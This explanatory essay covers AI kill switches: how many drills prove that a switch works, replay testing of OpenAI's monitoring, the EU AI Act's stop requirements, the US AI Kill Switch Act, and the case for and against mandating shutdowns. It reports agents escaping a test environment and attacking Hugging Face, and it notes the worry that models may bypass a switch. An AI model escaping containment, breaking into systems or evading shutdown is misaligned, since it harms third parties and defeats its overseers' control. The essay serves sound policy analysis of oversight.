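One person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require two, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart. If stopping is dangerous too, as with a fleet of driverless cars, the company should also rehearse how it will get everything to a safe place.

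#### How much a successful drill proves

If a switch works in every one of *n* independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with that record (at 95% confidence) is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

Twenty successful drills are therefore consistent with a switch that fails about 14% of the time. It takes about 300 successes to show that a switch fails less than 1% of the time. Waking staff 300 times is impractical, but software can run the technical part of the drill every night against the fake bank, while people practise the decision a few times a year. The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the real emergency, and 300 trials on one type of rule would not have found Cloudflare's bug.

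Replaying an old incident is another useful test. OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face through its improved monitoring. According to Business Today, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the engineers already knew about this attack when they improved the system, so it may do less well on a new one. A replay also tests only detection, and in September the run continued for more than two hours even though the detection worked.

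### What the law requires

The clearest legal duty to build a stop is in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system and doesn't require drills.

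These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as toys.

The EU already has a different power over general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots and agents. Alex Goryachev, a commentator on AI policy, points out that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request measures as strong as withdrawing a model from the EU market. That power is meant for models that are too dangerous to sell, and it would be little help when a misbehaving agent has to be stopped right away.

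The main US proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Goryachev, it would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend, according to a news report on the website of Lieu's office. Goryachev lists the bill as with the House Committee on Homeland Security, so it is not law and may never become law. The Senate also has a bill on the subject, and California issued an order in September 2026.

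### Should the law require a kill switch?

The best argument for a mandate is that companies tend to build a good stop only after they have needed one. OpenAI announced Control Room four months after its agents attacked Hugging Face and two months after the run that nobody stopped promptly. Airbus and Knight Capital were also late. A law would also cover companies that haven't had an incident yet.

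Voluntary promises leave gaps. The German broadcaster DW notes that the American industry's commitment on models before release doesn't require a kill switch. It also notes that a switch in released products would not have stopped models still in testing, as OpenAI's were in July. A legal duty could also settle who has to act. Perez's study of AI incidents has coding problems, but it found that lack of authority was a more common problem than lack of technology.

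Opponents worry about disruption, since many businesses may depend on one model, and shutting it down for everyone could interrupt their customer service, software and perhaps medical work at the same time. Cloudflare's 25-minute outage gives some idea of how far a fault in one shared service can spread. This is a serious objection to shutting down a whole model, but it applies only weakly to stopping a single job or customer. A sensible law would therefore require companies to be able to do both, and to try the smaller stop first when there is time.

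A kill switch also requires a decision about who should have the authority to use it. A government official usually knows less than the developer about what a system is doing, and could order a shutdown by mistake or for political reasons. The developer knows more but loses money with every stop. One compromise is to let officials order a shutdown that lapses after a day or two unless a court extends it. That limits the damage from a bad order, though a court would struggle to judge the technical evidence so quickly.

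A kill switch may not be feasible for every system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop it. Control Room suggests a partial answer, because a company that runs its own models can make every request depend on one central permission. This doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because its developer can't stop copies on other people's computers. A law ordering the developer to do so would be an infeasible instruction. DW also mentions the concern that future models may be able to bypass a switch, which nobody can rule out. A switch that might one day fail is still worth having, as long as nobody relaxes other protections because of it.

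On balance, the case for requiring companies to have a working kill switch, test it and name the people who may use it is stronger than the case for letting officials order shutdowns. That requirement would have helped in September, when the problem was inside the company, and it carries little risk of abuse.

Neither would be much help to a business that runs an agent on another company's model, because, as Goryachev notes, such a business can shut down only its own integration. It can revoke the agent's access to its bank account, but it can't stop the model or any copy of the agent running on the supplier's computers. Before signing a contract, it should ask the supplier who can stop them, how long that takes, and when someone last tried.
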